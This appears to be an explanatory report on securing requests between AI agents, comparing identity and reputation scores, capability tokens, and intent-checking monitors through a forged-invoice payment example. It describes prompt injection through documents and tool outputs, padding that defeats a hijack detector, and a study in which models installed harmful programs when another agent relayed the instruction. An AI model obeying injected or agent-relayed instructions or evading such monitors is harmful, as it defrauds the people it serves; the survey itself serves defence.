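*AgentValve* limits the money at risk instead. Honest agents limit how much trust they extend to others, which also caps the total that everyone behind a malicious agent can gain, however many identities they create. A newcomer still can't do much business until it persuades an established agent to extend it some trust.

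### A fresh name for a bad one

An agent with a bad record can also abandon its identity and return under a new name. Under the Beta formula, an agent with two good dealings and eight bad ones scores 3/12, or 0.25, while a newcomer scores 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents cannot change identity, which leaves the problem to whoever issues the names. The option of starting again also weakens an owner's incentive to behave well, because the owner can escape a bad record.

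AgentMesh has a similar gap. An agent whose score has fallen to 350 would get 500 under a new identity, and by default 500 is enough for most actions. Every agent must have a human sponsor, but the specification requires only an email address containing an "@" sign. It recommends verifying the sponsor before an agent rises above the standard tier, but the agent may already have done damage under its new identity by then.

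The obvious remedy is to treat newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have earned a reputation. For agents, this could mean small orders, payment in advance or a human check on every request. Cheating and then changing names becomes less attractive because the cheat has to start again as a newcomer, but honest newcomers face the same poor treatment.

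Friedman and Resnick proved that distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid. They modelled a large population whose members meet at random, have limited lifetimes, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. They found that no stable pattern of behaviour produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept worse treatment until they establish a good record. The theorem concerns an idealised game, but the same problem applies to AI agents, because an agent with no other information cannot tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

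*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on the problem of easily replaced names, lists payments for identifiers and identifier commitments as possible remedies. A payment must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a fee that would deter a $48,000 fraud would also keep out most small suppliers. Under an identifier commitment, an issuer gives each party a single name for a particular setting and refuses to replace it. A company can do something similar for its own agents by letting only its administrators register them. Strangers would need an issuer that both sides trust to recognise a returning party, whereas ERC-8004 lets anyone register a new agent for the price of a transaction.

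## The case for limiting what a request can set in motion

A payments agent that cannot tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat can still limit how much money it could lose to either. People who favour narrow limits apply the same reasoning to senders the agent knows well, because even an honest sender can pass on a forged invoice. They argue that if the receiver cannot reliably judge senders or what their requests mean, a request should carry only the authority its task needs, so that a wrong judgment does limited damage. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents.

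### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a shared compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. It stored these in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.

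Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a fault in each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

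The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the engineers, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and programs needed permission for things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

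The payments agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has its own authority over the company's bank account, and it acts for a purchasing agent that has none. The $48,000 request contains an account number, just as the user's command contained a file name. The bank checks whether the payments agent is allowed to make transfers, which it is.

### Names that carry no permission

A program has ambient authority if it can act on a resource just by naming the resource and the action, because the system grants permission based on the program's identity or role. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the problem to access control lists. Each resource, such as a file, has a list of the users who may access it. A program has to learn the file's name some other way, so the name and the permission come from separate sources. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name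 and the engineers supplied the permission. When the compiler combined them, the user could damage a file they had no right to open.

A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name has no effect.

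The company could do the same with payments. Finance would create a capability for each registered supplier's account, and the purchasing agent would request a payment by handing one over. A forged invoice can include a new account number but not a capability for that account, so the purchasing agent would have no way to request the payment even if it accepted the invoice as genuine.

Access lists also tend to give programs more permission than they need. Administrators have to keep the names on the lists up to date, which is practical for employees but not for programs that start and stop all day. List-based systems therefore usually let every program run with all the permissions of the user account that started it. This suits agents badly, since they may create helpers for two-minute jobs. With capabilities, an agent can give a helper only the permissions its job requires.

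Miller and colleagues argue, contrary to critics, that an owner can take back a capability that another program already holds. The owner can do this by giving out access to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests to the real resource. If finance gives the purchasing agent a capability for a forwarder, switching the forwarder off ends access for the agent and for any program the agent passed the capability to.

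Confusion is still possible with capabilities. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can misuse its authority if it tries every capability it holds until one works. A payments agent with capabilities for both suppliers and payroll has to keep track of what each one is for. A language model is poorly suited to this because it might match a request with the wrong capability. It would be safer for ordinary software to store the capabilities and use only the one that arrived with the request.

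### One payment under a narrow token

Agents on different machines need capabilities that can travel over a network. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token made of signed blocks. The first block sets the outer limits, and each agent that passes the task on adds a block of its own. Every added block must obey the attenuation rule:

child permissions ⊆ parent permissions

The symbol ⊆ means that the parent block permits everything the child block permits, so an agent can pass on no more authority than it received.

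Suppose the company has ordered bearings for $4,200. At 10:00 its finance software issues a token for that task alone. The token allows up to $5,000 in payments, only to registered accounts, and expires after 15 minutes. The purchasing agent narrows the token and sends it to the payments agent.

| Block | Signed by | Gives authority to | Highest amount | Accounts | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
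| 0 | Finance software | Purchasing agent | $5,000 | Any registered supplier's | 10:15 |
| 1 | Purchasing agent | Payments agent | $4,200 | The bearing supplier's registered account | 10:10 |

The receiving software looks up the finance software's public key and checks the signature on block 0. It then checks that the purchasing agent, which block 0 names, signed block 1. Next it compares the limits and confirms that $4,200 is within $5,000, the bearing supplier is one of the registered suppliers, and 10:10 is earlier than 10:15. It also checks the clock and the number of times agents have passed the authority on, which Prakash limits to three by default. Finally, it checks the payment against all of these limits. No language model takes part, and the receiver doesn't have to contact finance.

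If the forged invoice arrives at 10:03, the purchasing agent asks for $48,000 to go to the new account. The request fails two checks, because the amount exceeds $5,000 and the account is not registered. If the agent writes $48,000 into its own block, that block allows more than its parent does, so the software rejects it. If the agent alters block 0, the finance software's signature no longer matches. A forged invoice for $4,800 would pass the limit in block 0 but fail the check on the account.

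The protection depends on who sets the limits. Here the finance software set them from the purchase order before any agent read the invoice. If the purchasing agent could have obtained a token for whatever sum it believed the company owed, it would have asked for $48,000 and received a valid token.

Prakash's design leaves some checks to other software. Each token has a spending limit but no running balance, so two payments of $4,900 could both pass unless the bank tool records the first. The ready-made rules cover tools, budget, expiry and the number of handovers, so a company that wants to restrict accounts would have to write its own rule. Each added block must also include the agent's reason for passing the task on, but the verifier checks only that the reason isn't blank, so "Pay overdue supplier invoice" would pass.

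In Prakash's tests, the software rejected all 600 attacks, which included widened permissions, expired tokens and altered signatures. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds of attack, missing only blank explanations and handovers beyond the limit. In a trial with two agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.7 seconds, so speed is no reason to avoid it. But all the attacks were on the tokens, and none involved an agent that someone had tricked into making a harmful request within its limits.

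### Who can narrow a token

Under OAuth, an agent that wants to pass on less authority than it has normally returns to the authorization server for a new token. An extension called token exchange lets the new token name the acting agent in its "act" field. For example, the token might name a finance employee as the person the agents serve, the payments agent as the current actor, and the purchasing agent, nested inside, as an earlier actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, so the receiving service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow access.

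The standard also does not define how to preserve and check the path through several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They propose six ways to do so. Until services adopt something similar, a token can list the purchasing agent without proving that it took part.

Macaroons let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build them with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. If the bank's secret key is K, the codes for a payment token might be:

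s₀ = HMAC(K, random number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 5000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "account = bearing supplier's")

The purchasing agent receives the first condition and s₁. It adds the second condition, computes s₂ and passes on s₂ but not s₁. The payments agent can add a third condition in the same way, but it can't remove the second, because that would require s₁. The bank checks the token by recomputing the whole series from K. Every condition must hold, so adding "amount ≤ 48000" doesn't raise the $5,000 limit.

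The drawback is that only the bank can check a macaroon, because checking requires K, and anyone who has K can also create new macaroons. Biscuit, the token format that Prakash builds on, uses public-key signatures instead, so the payments agent could check the token itself before acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) presents both formats as suited to decentralised and changing networks of agents.

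A company that runs all its own agents may not need either. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) applies the attenuation rule within OAuth. The authorization server sets limits for a group of agents and gives each member a token within those limits. The server is therefore involved in every grant, which is a burden across organisations but gives a single company one place to manage permissions.

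Macaroons can also require evidence from a third party. Finance could add a condition that the warehouse system confirm the bearings have arrived, and the bank would then refuse to pay without a fresh confirmation. This makes the permission depend on whether the company owes the money, which goes further than limiting the damage. It works only for facts that somebody thought to require in advance and that a trustworthy system can confirm.

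### What an A2A approval covers

An A2A agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause its task and request that authority. If the agent it asks is working for someone else, that agent can pause its own task too, so the request may pass through several agents before it reaches a person. Ghumare advises sending the resulting credential by a separate channel, because if it came back through the chain, every agent along the way could read it.

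The A2A specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. Under the specification, the pause does not itself grant permission, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause also covers later messages on the same task. A company's own software, the issuer of the credential or an extension to A2A can set different terms.

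Suppose a finance manager approves the $4,200 payment during such a pause. One company's software might treat this as permission for that transfer only, while another's might treat it as permission for any payment until the task closes. If the forged invoice arrives while the task is still open, the second company could lose $48,000 even though the manager approved only $4,200.

AGNTCY proposes to fill this gap by extending its task-based access control. In the current version, administrators set rules for the tools an agent may call, and each rule allows the call, denies it or requires approval. The server checks the rules on each call, so a change can take effect immediately. Despite the name, these rules give an agent standing authority that does not depend on the task. A rule that lets an agent use a payment tool without approval applies equally to payments of $48 and $48,000.

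Under the proposal, an approval would produce a signed permission for one task. The permission would specify the agent, the action and the resource, and would soon expire. In AGNTCY's example, the permission allows an agent to restart one particular service. For the bearings, it would cover a single transfer to a single account.

The requesting agent would also declare which skill it wants and what actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The receiving agent would compare this declaration with the apparent request in the message, and refuse or pause if the work went beyond what was declared. A declaration can only narrow the requesting agent's existing authority, because otherwise any agent could gain new powers by declaring them.

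As of August 2026, nobody had built the declaration format, the signed permission or the link between AGNTCY's approvals and A2A's pause. IETF's *AAP* (2026), a competing proposal, uses short-lived grants and limits how long a revocation can take to reach every organisation involved.

AGNTCY accepts that these permissions cannot capture a task's purpose. The signed permission can restrict the action, the resource and the task number. A person approving a step can see the original objective, but it is free text, and no server can check a call against it.

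### Letting trust set the limits

Someone still has to decide how much authority each agent should get. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives this decision to software that recalculates each agent's authority at every step. The paper responds to the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, the finding that more trust between agents improves their joint work but also exposes them to more harm.

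The software keeps five scores for each agent. The epistemic score reflects how reliable the agent's claims are, and the behavioural score reflects how well it cooperates. The other three cover its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score is a weighted share of the checks the agent has passed, with older results counting less and failures counting more than successes. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

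A weak score then pulls down the scores that depend on it:

effective score = own score × (1 − C × (1 − prerequisite score))

C is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the dependence. An agent that cooperates well but is usually wrong might have a behavioural score of 0.95 and an epistemic score of 0.20. If C is 1, its effective behavioural score is 0.19. The software combines the five effective scores into an average that stays close to the lowest of them and gives more weight to whichever kind of failure has recently done the most harm. The agent gets a capability only if the average reaches that capability's threshold and any scores it specifically requires reach their own thresholds.

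Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent cannot keep access to a risky capability through good behaviour once a prerequisite score has fallen far enough. With five equal weights and the settings in their simulation, this guarantee holds for a threshold of 0.55 once the epistemic score drops below about 0.42.

The simulation followed a single agent in each of 400 runs. The agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps, then began to fail 70% of its epistemic checks while still passing 93% of its behavioural ones. The software withdrew the risky capability an average of 3.1 steps later, with a median of 2. In separate checks of the mathematics, the combined score stayed within its predicted bounds in all 20,000 random trials, and the simulated scores settled within 0.007 of the formula's value on average.

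The quick withdrawal may depend a lot on the choice of threshold. After 80 steps, three failed checks in a row would lower an epistemic score of 0.75 only to about 0.64. The combined score dropped below 0.55 so soon that it can't have been far above that level while the agent was still reliable. A few chance failures might therefore cut off an honest agent too, and Nipu and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

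The simulation also used random numbers in place of real checks and involved no language models or messages. The method assumes that some test can detect when an agent's claims become unreliable. The purchasing agent has made 300 correct requests and is now wrong about one invoice, so its scores would still be high when it asked for the $48,000. The method is better suited to an agent that goes wrong repeatedly, in a setting where no single mistake does much harm.

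### Harm within the limits

A forger could first write to finance and persuade someone to register the new account, then send an invoice for $4,200. The token would pass every signature and limit check, but the money would go to the forger. Prakash places such misuse outside the protocol's scope, along with agents that collude within their permissions.

Defenders of limits reply that the company loses $4,200 rather than $48,000, provided the bank tool keeps track of what each token has already paid for. The limits also mean that the company has to answer the hard question, whether an account is genuine, only when the account enters the register and not each time an invoice arrives. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the company can phone them when they do. This answer is strong for payments but weaker for secrets, because an agent that may read one confidential file and send one email can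 leak the entire file.

Some tasks also need permissions that nobody can list at the start. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, whose developers know in advance which services it will call, with agents, which find resources as they work and may need a decision halfway through a task. If the bearings are out of stock and the only alternative costs $6,300 from an unregistered supplier, the narrow token blocks a sensible purchase.

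The agent can ask for more, using the pause A2A provides for this. But whoever answers has to decide whether the new purchase makes sense, so the company still relies on someone's judgment of the request. Limits reduce how often that judgment is needed, and they let routine payments go through without it.

If agents ask for permission too often, people will be tempted to grant more than the task needs. Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that an agent request all the permissions for a workflow together, so that users don't have to consent repeatedly. The purchasing agent would then have the right to request payments while it was still reading suppliers' emails. A separate program could hold the broad permission and issue a narrow token for each step, which is practical because macaroons take so little computation to create that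 each can expire within seconds. This would add little protection if that program also read the emails, or if it issued whatever token the purchasing agent asked for.

The server also has to enforce these limits. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that none required authentication. A server that accepts calls from anyone will not check a chain of permissions either.

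Such a system may take fewer resources to build than it seems. Hardy reported that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than those built on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. Systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms were less successful, and some suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. A company that adds delegation tokens to its existing accounts and access lists is building this kind of mixed system.

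## The case for checking what a request is meant to achieve

Limits on authority can let a forged $4,200 invoice through and block a sensible $6,300 purchase. To handle these cases correctly, the payments agent has to know whether the company owes the money on the invoice and whether it wants the parts in the purchase. People who favour semantic validation argue that an agent should check such facts directly, because identity, past behaviour and permission are only indirect evidence of them.

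The strongest examples in favour of checking purpose are requests with nothing else wrong with them. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can use its permission to read email either to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The agent, its record and its permission are the same in both cases, and only the purpose differs. The right answer can also depend on which agent receives the request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a security agent may properly analyse a malicious prompt that a travel agent should never follow.

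### Fixed rules

Software can partly check a request's purpose without a language model if the request arrives as separate fields rather than free text. Accounts clerks have long done this by hand, comparing each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. For the payments agent, the rules might require that the order is open, the warehouse has received the goods, the invoice is unpaid, and the account matches the one on file.

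If the company never ordered $48,000 of goods, the forged request fails the first rule. If the forger copied a real order and the goods have arrived, the request fails only the last rule. If finance has also registered the forger's account, the request passes every rule.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a more general version. Whoever starts a session declares its purpose as a set of permitted resources and types of action, and software compares each later action with this declaration. As in AGNTCY's proposal, the declaration can only narrow an agent's permissions. When an action doesn't fit, the software can deny it, allow it with extra logging, or allow it and flag it. Only the "deny" setting would stop the $48,000 payment. Even with that setting, an agent can take a pointless action that matches the declaration, such as ordering bearings for a machine the company has just sold.

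In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) tested fixed rules on simulated chains of agents working for US government agencies. Software checked every call against a list of permitted operations and every output against a list of permitted types. These checks stopped all 150 attacks and none of the 366 honest requests. The system also used a language model to check intent, but the lists had already caught every attack. Each category of attack broke a rule that the system enforced, so the test provides little evidence about harmful requests that break no rule.

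### Comparing a request with a stated purpose

A language model can judge requests that no rule-writer foresaw, but it needs a statement of purpose to compare them with. In Patil's system, a small model reads one sentence describing the agent's authorised goal and another describing the new subtask, then judges whether they contradict each other. Training it on 190 government examples raised its detection of malicious subtasks from 1.7% to 88.3%. When Patil tested the intent check alone against carefully reworded attacks, it missed 20 of 23. A request to pay a supplier's invoice "to its updated account" does not contradict a payments agent's goal, so it would probably pass the check even without rewording.

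Copty and colleagues, at Microsoft, give the model a fuller description, drawn from three trusted sources: the organisation's policies, the duties of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies override the role's duties, and both override the developer's configuration. A lower source can add details but cannot permit something that a higher one forbids. The current request is not a trusted source, because it is what is being checked.

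A language model condenses these sources into an Intent Profile with five parts. The last column gives an example for the payments agent.

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's mission and what counts as success | Pay what the company owes, once and on time |
| Function | Tasks it may perform | Supplier invoices, but not payroll |
| Tools | Tools it may use, and when | Bank transfers only with a matching order |
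| Data | Permitted sources and uses | Take account numbers from the register, never from an invoice |
| Boundaries | What to refuse or refer to a person | Hold payments to a changed account until the supplier confirms by phone |

The last two entries give the checker clear grounds to stop the $48,000 payment. Without them, paying an approved supplier fits the agent's purpose, and nothing in the profile shows who owns the account. The method therefore depends on somebody having written down the relevant policy. Its advantage is that the policy can be in a finance manual the agent's developer has never read.

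Copty and colleagues define intent preservation over a whole run. If P is the profile, aₜ is what the agent does at step t and hₜ is the context at that point, the agent has preserved its intent when:

C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 for every step t

C equals 1 if the action is consistent with the profile and 0 otherwise, so a single inconsistent step counts as "intent drift". An agent that receives a malicious request and refuses it has preserved its intent. In practice nobody can compute C exactly, so a language model estimates it.

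The first experiment used 887 artificial requests to 35 agents. A program set the correct label for each request before a language model wrote the text, and a manual review of 100 samples found 98 labelled correctly. The classifier labelled each request as benign, malicious, innocent but outside the agent's role, or a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent. It was scored by macro-F1, which combines, for each label, the share of the classifier's uses of that label that were correct with the share of true cases it found, then averages the results over the four labels.

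The classifier scored 43% when given only the request and its surrounding conversation. Adding the raw policies and configuration raised the score to 45%, and replacing them with the profile, an organised statement of the agent's purpose drawn from those documents, raised it to 79%. The biggest improvement was on innocent requests outside the agent's role, where F1 rose from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile. Part of the gain may be due to the benchmark, whose labels came from a similarly structured description of each agent.

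The second experiment was a harder test because the researchers did not write the benchmark. AgentDojo is a public set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the tools return. Its software checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Copty and colleagues scored 10,536 completed runs, including 2,480 successful attacks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen run from the rest. The profile-based monitor reached 0.949, compared with 0.897 for a monitor given the raw configuration and 0.843 for one given only the run.

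AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor from Meta that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, scored 0.909. At the fixed threshold, however, 95.9% of its alarms were correct, compared with 75.9% for the profile-based monitor. The profile-based monitor caught slightly more attacks (93.3% against 91.2%). A company would have to choose its own threshold to benefit from the profile-based monitor's better ranking.

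These monitors examined runs that had already finished, so they would have detected the $48,000 payment only after the money had gone. In a third experiment, a model used the profile to rewrite or block incoming text before a simulated agent saw it. The share of requests handled correctly, averaged over the four labels, rose from 69% to 85%, but for benign requests the share fell from 97% to 91%. None of the experiments specifically tested one agent's requests to another.

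### Asking the principal by another route

A third method is to ask the person or organisation the agents work for, through a channel the requesting agent does not control. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard for this called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent sends its request to the company's identity provider, which prompts the finance manager on their registered phone. If the manager approves, the provider issues the agent a token. The manager doesn't need to be logged in to anything when the request arrives.

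The prompt for the $48,000 payment would need to show more than the supplier's name and the amount. If it also showed the old account beside the new one and stated that nobody had phoned the supplier, the manager would have more reason to object. But the manager may not know who owns the new account either. The principal can confirm that the company wants to pay, while only the supplier or its bank can confirm where the money should go. A separate check is therefore useful only if it reaches someone who knows the fact in question, using contact details that did not come from the invoice.

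People also pay less attention over time to what they approve if the prompts come too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes it among users of the company's coding agent, which asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that human approval through CIBA cannot keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make.

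Anthropic's auto mode has software make many of these decisions in two stages. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), adding the second stage reduced the share of 10,000 real tool calls that were wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

### Scores that measure where things came from

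Some proposals with "intent" in their name check something else. Shi and colleagues divide an agent's work into forming beliefs, forming an intention and obtaining permission. They allow an action only if this ratio is high enough:

safety margin = (belief trust × intent trust) / risk

intent trust ≈ tool trust × return-value trust

Tool trust depends on the tool's supply chain, so a signed tool from a known provider scores highly. Return-value trust depends on how likely the tool's output is to contain hidden instructions, so a short, structured reply scores higher than a raw web page. The bank's own payment tool would score well on both. It would get the same intent trust score for the forged $48,000 invoice as for the real $4,200 one, because the score measures where something came from, not what the action is for.

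Belief trust does not fill the gap. It takes into account where an agent got its information, but every outside invoice counts as a poor source, whether forged or honest. If the payments agent sees only a request from the company's own purchasing agent, it may even treat the forger's claim as coming from a good source.

Shi and colleagues reintroduce purpose when they apply the formula. In one case study, hidden text in a web advertisement instructs an agent to transfer money. They set intent trust at 0.3 because the transfer has nothing to do with the user's browsing. This is a sensible judgment about meaning, but the formula has no term for it and they give no method of calculating it. The thresholds also need revising. Trust can't exceed 1, so an action with a risk of 0.9, as in their other case study, can score at most 1.11. The required margin there is 1.2, so even a perfectly trusted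 action would fail.

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures provenance more precisely. Its software, AttnLocate, uses the model's internal attention weights to find the text that led the model to call a tool, then checks whether the source of that text had the authority to prompt the call. It caught 93.4% of attacks while wrongly flagging 6.7% of other runs. AttnLocate would probably identify a forged account number as the text behind the $48,000 payment, but it would identify a real supplier's account number in the same way. The authority check would then either pass both or flag both, depending on whether the company lets invoices guide payments.

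### What the checker reads and what it knows

One objection is that a language model checking the request reads the same text that misled the sender, and may be misled too. The usual reply is to keep the suspicious text away from the checker. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) gave AlignmentCheck only the user's request and the agent's tool calls, leaving out everything the tools had returned, including the attackers' text. It still reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo.

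Detectors trained on examples did much worse on unfamiliar data. After training on another benchmark, none ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance, although some had been almost perfect on familiar data. Some relied on cues that an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to each injected text cut one detector's catch rate from 77.1% to 3.3%. These results support the case for judging an agent's actions against what its principal asked for, though Meta may have refined AlignmentCheck's instructions with AgentDojo in mind.

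If the invoice is hidden in the payment case, the checker sees only "pay this month's invoices" and a transfer to a supplier, so it has no reason to object. It would do better with a few facts from sources the forger cannot write to, such as the account on file and the date it last changed. Those records would then provide most of the protection, with the language model useful for identifying which records are relevant.

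A second objection is that the goal may be unstated. Patil lists eight instructions whose wording fits both an honest and a harmful purpose. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean community support or the sale of personal data to insurers. The untrained intent model classified all eight as neutral, and Patil concludes that no fixed procedure could separate the two meanings from the words alone. One remedy is to ask which partners would receive the data and why. This works when the sender is honest or the checker can verify the answer elsewhere.

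Goals also differ between organisations. A supplier wants early payment and the buyer may want to pay as late as the contract allows, so neither side's agent can treat the other side's purpose as its own. Copty and colleagues rank policies within a single organisation, but their ranking doesn't cover which policy takes precedence when two organisations disagree. The practical answer is to check requests against something both sides have accepted, such as an order or a contract, although the check then covers only what they wrote down.

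### When bad requests are rare

The most serious practical objection is arithmetical. Suppose agents send 100,000 requests and 100 of them are bad. A checker that detects 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 2% of good ones stops 95 of the bad ones. It also stops 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Of its 2,093 alarms, only 95 are right, which is about 4.5%, and five bad requests still get through. In general, if b is the share of requests that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

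share of alarms that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When bad requests are very rare (b is small), the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. In this example, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before half the alarms were right. This problem tends not to show up in published tests because they contain so many attacks. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks detectors catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is a better measure. But if one request in a thousand is bad, only 9% of alarms at that setting would be right, even if the detector caught every attack.

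The table applies the published rates to the same 100,000 requests. The false-alarm rate for the Intent Profile is calculated from the share of its alarms that were correct. The rates come from different tests, so the table does not show which method is better.

| Checker | Bad requests detected | Good requests flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 2% | 1,998 | 4.5% |
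| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 17,283 | 0.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 3,796 | 2.3% |
| Intent Profile monitor | 93.3% | about 9.1% | about 9,100 | 1.0% |
| AttnLocate | 93.4% | 6.7% | 6,693 | 1.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 83% | 0.4% | 400 | 17% |

The results can also vary a lot between settings. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 3.8% of benign runs on AgentDojo but 31.3% on a second benchmark.

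Defenders of semantic validation reply that a false alarm need not block a request for long. If each alarm takes a five-minute phone call to check, 2,093 alarms take about 174 hours. That time is well spent if each bad request would have lost the company $48,000, because stopping 95 of them saves $4.56 million. If the average loss is $50, the same work saves $4,750, or about $27 an hour, and the company may prefer to accept the losses.

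A better reply is to run the checker only where bad requests are likely. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 requests involve a new bank account, and all 100 bad ones are among them. A simple rule can pick out those 500. If the checker's rates stay the same, it raises 95 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 92% are right. But the false alarm rate would probably rise, because an honest change of account looks much like a forged one. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary honest runs but 38.7% of those designed to resemble attacks. If the checker flagged 38.7% of the 400 honest changes, it would raise about 155 false alarms, and 38% of its alarms would be right, which is still far better than the 4.5% when it checks every request.

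With only 500 cases, though, the company could phone every supplier and do without the checker. The language model is more useful where no simple rule can pick out the risky requests, such as when one agent asks another for documents or changes to a program.

### Whether intent can be proved

Some researchers doubt that a check of purpose can be as certain as a check of a signature. Shi and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given set of permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates another program and deletes the system's files only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could then work out whether any program will ever finish. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that this is impossible. The theorem matters less to the payments agent, which needs an answer about one transfer, not about everything the purchasing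 agent might ever do.

Otsuka and colleagues make a different argument about what they call the semantic intent gap. They consider it a category error to assume that a request is sound because its cryptography is. A valid proof about an agent's code or permissions is not evidence about why the agent acted. Secure hardware can prove that an agent's code is unaltered, but it will still run the agent after an attacker has hijacked its reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can correctly establish that the same agent was allowed to open the database it is now leaking.

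Newer methods come closer to checking intent. Agent Behavioral Contracts attach rules to an agent's identity and check its actions against them, but an agent can obey every rule while pursuing the wrong goal. SVIP uses a model's internal states to show which model produced an output, but it can't show that the model's reasoning was free of manipulation. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether intent can ever be proved cryptographically or whether checking it has to rely on human governance instead of formal verification. They recommend research on how to involve people in the decisions where meaning matters most without slowing down everything else.

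Signed invoices and delivery confirmations can still reduce how much is left to judge. In the forged-invoice case, they would be more useful than proof of the sender's intent. The purchasing agent believes it is paying a real debt to a real supplier, so even a perfect test of its intent would approve the $48,000 payment.

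## Do AI agents comply because of who is asking?

A payments agent that sends $48,000 to a forger at a purchasing agent's request may have trusted the purchasing agent too much. Or it may have had instructions to do whatever the purchasing agent asked, assumed that another agent had already checked the invoice, or had no facts that gave it a reason to object. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

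To show that an agent complied because of who was asking, experimenters have to change the sender's identity while keeping the request, the evidence and the receiving agent's duties the same. Most experiments so far change at least two of these at once.

### One harmful instruction by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could be made to install a harmful program on the computer they were using. In the first set-up, a user sent the instruction directly. In the second, an ordinary user asked a question, and the agent found the instruction hidden in a document it looked up. In the third, the agent that read the document could not run programs, so it passed the instruction to a second agent that could.

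Of the 18 models tested, 17 complied at least once when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Llama 4 complied only when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that existing safety training mainly covers requests from humans.

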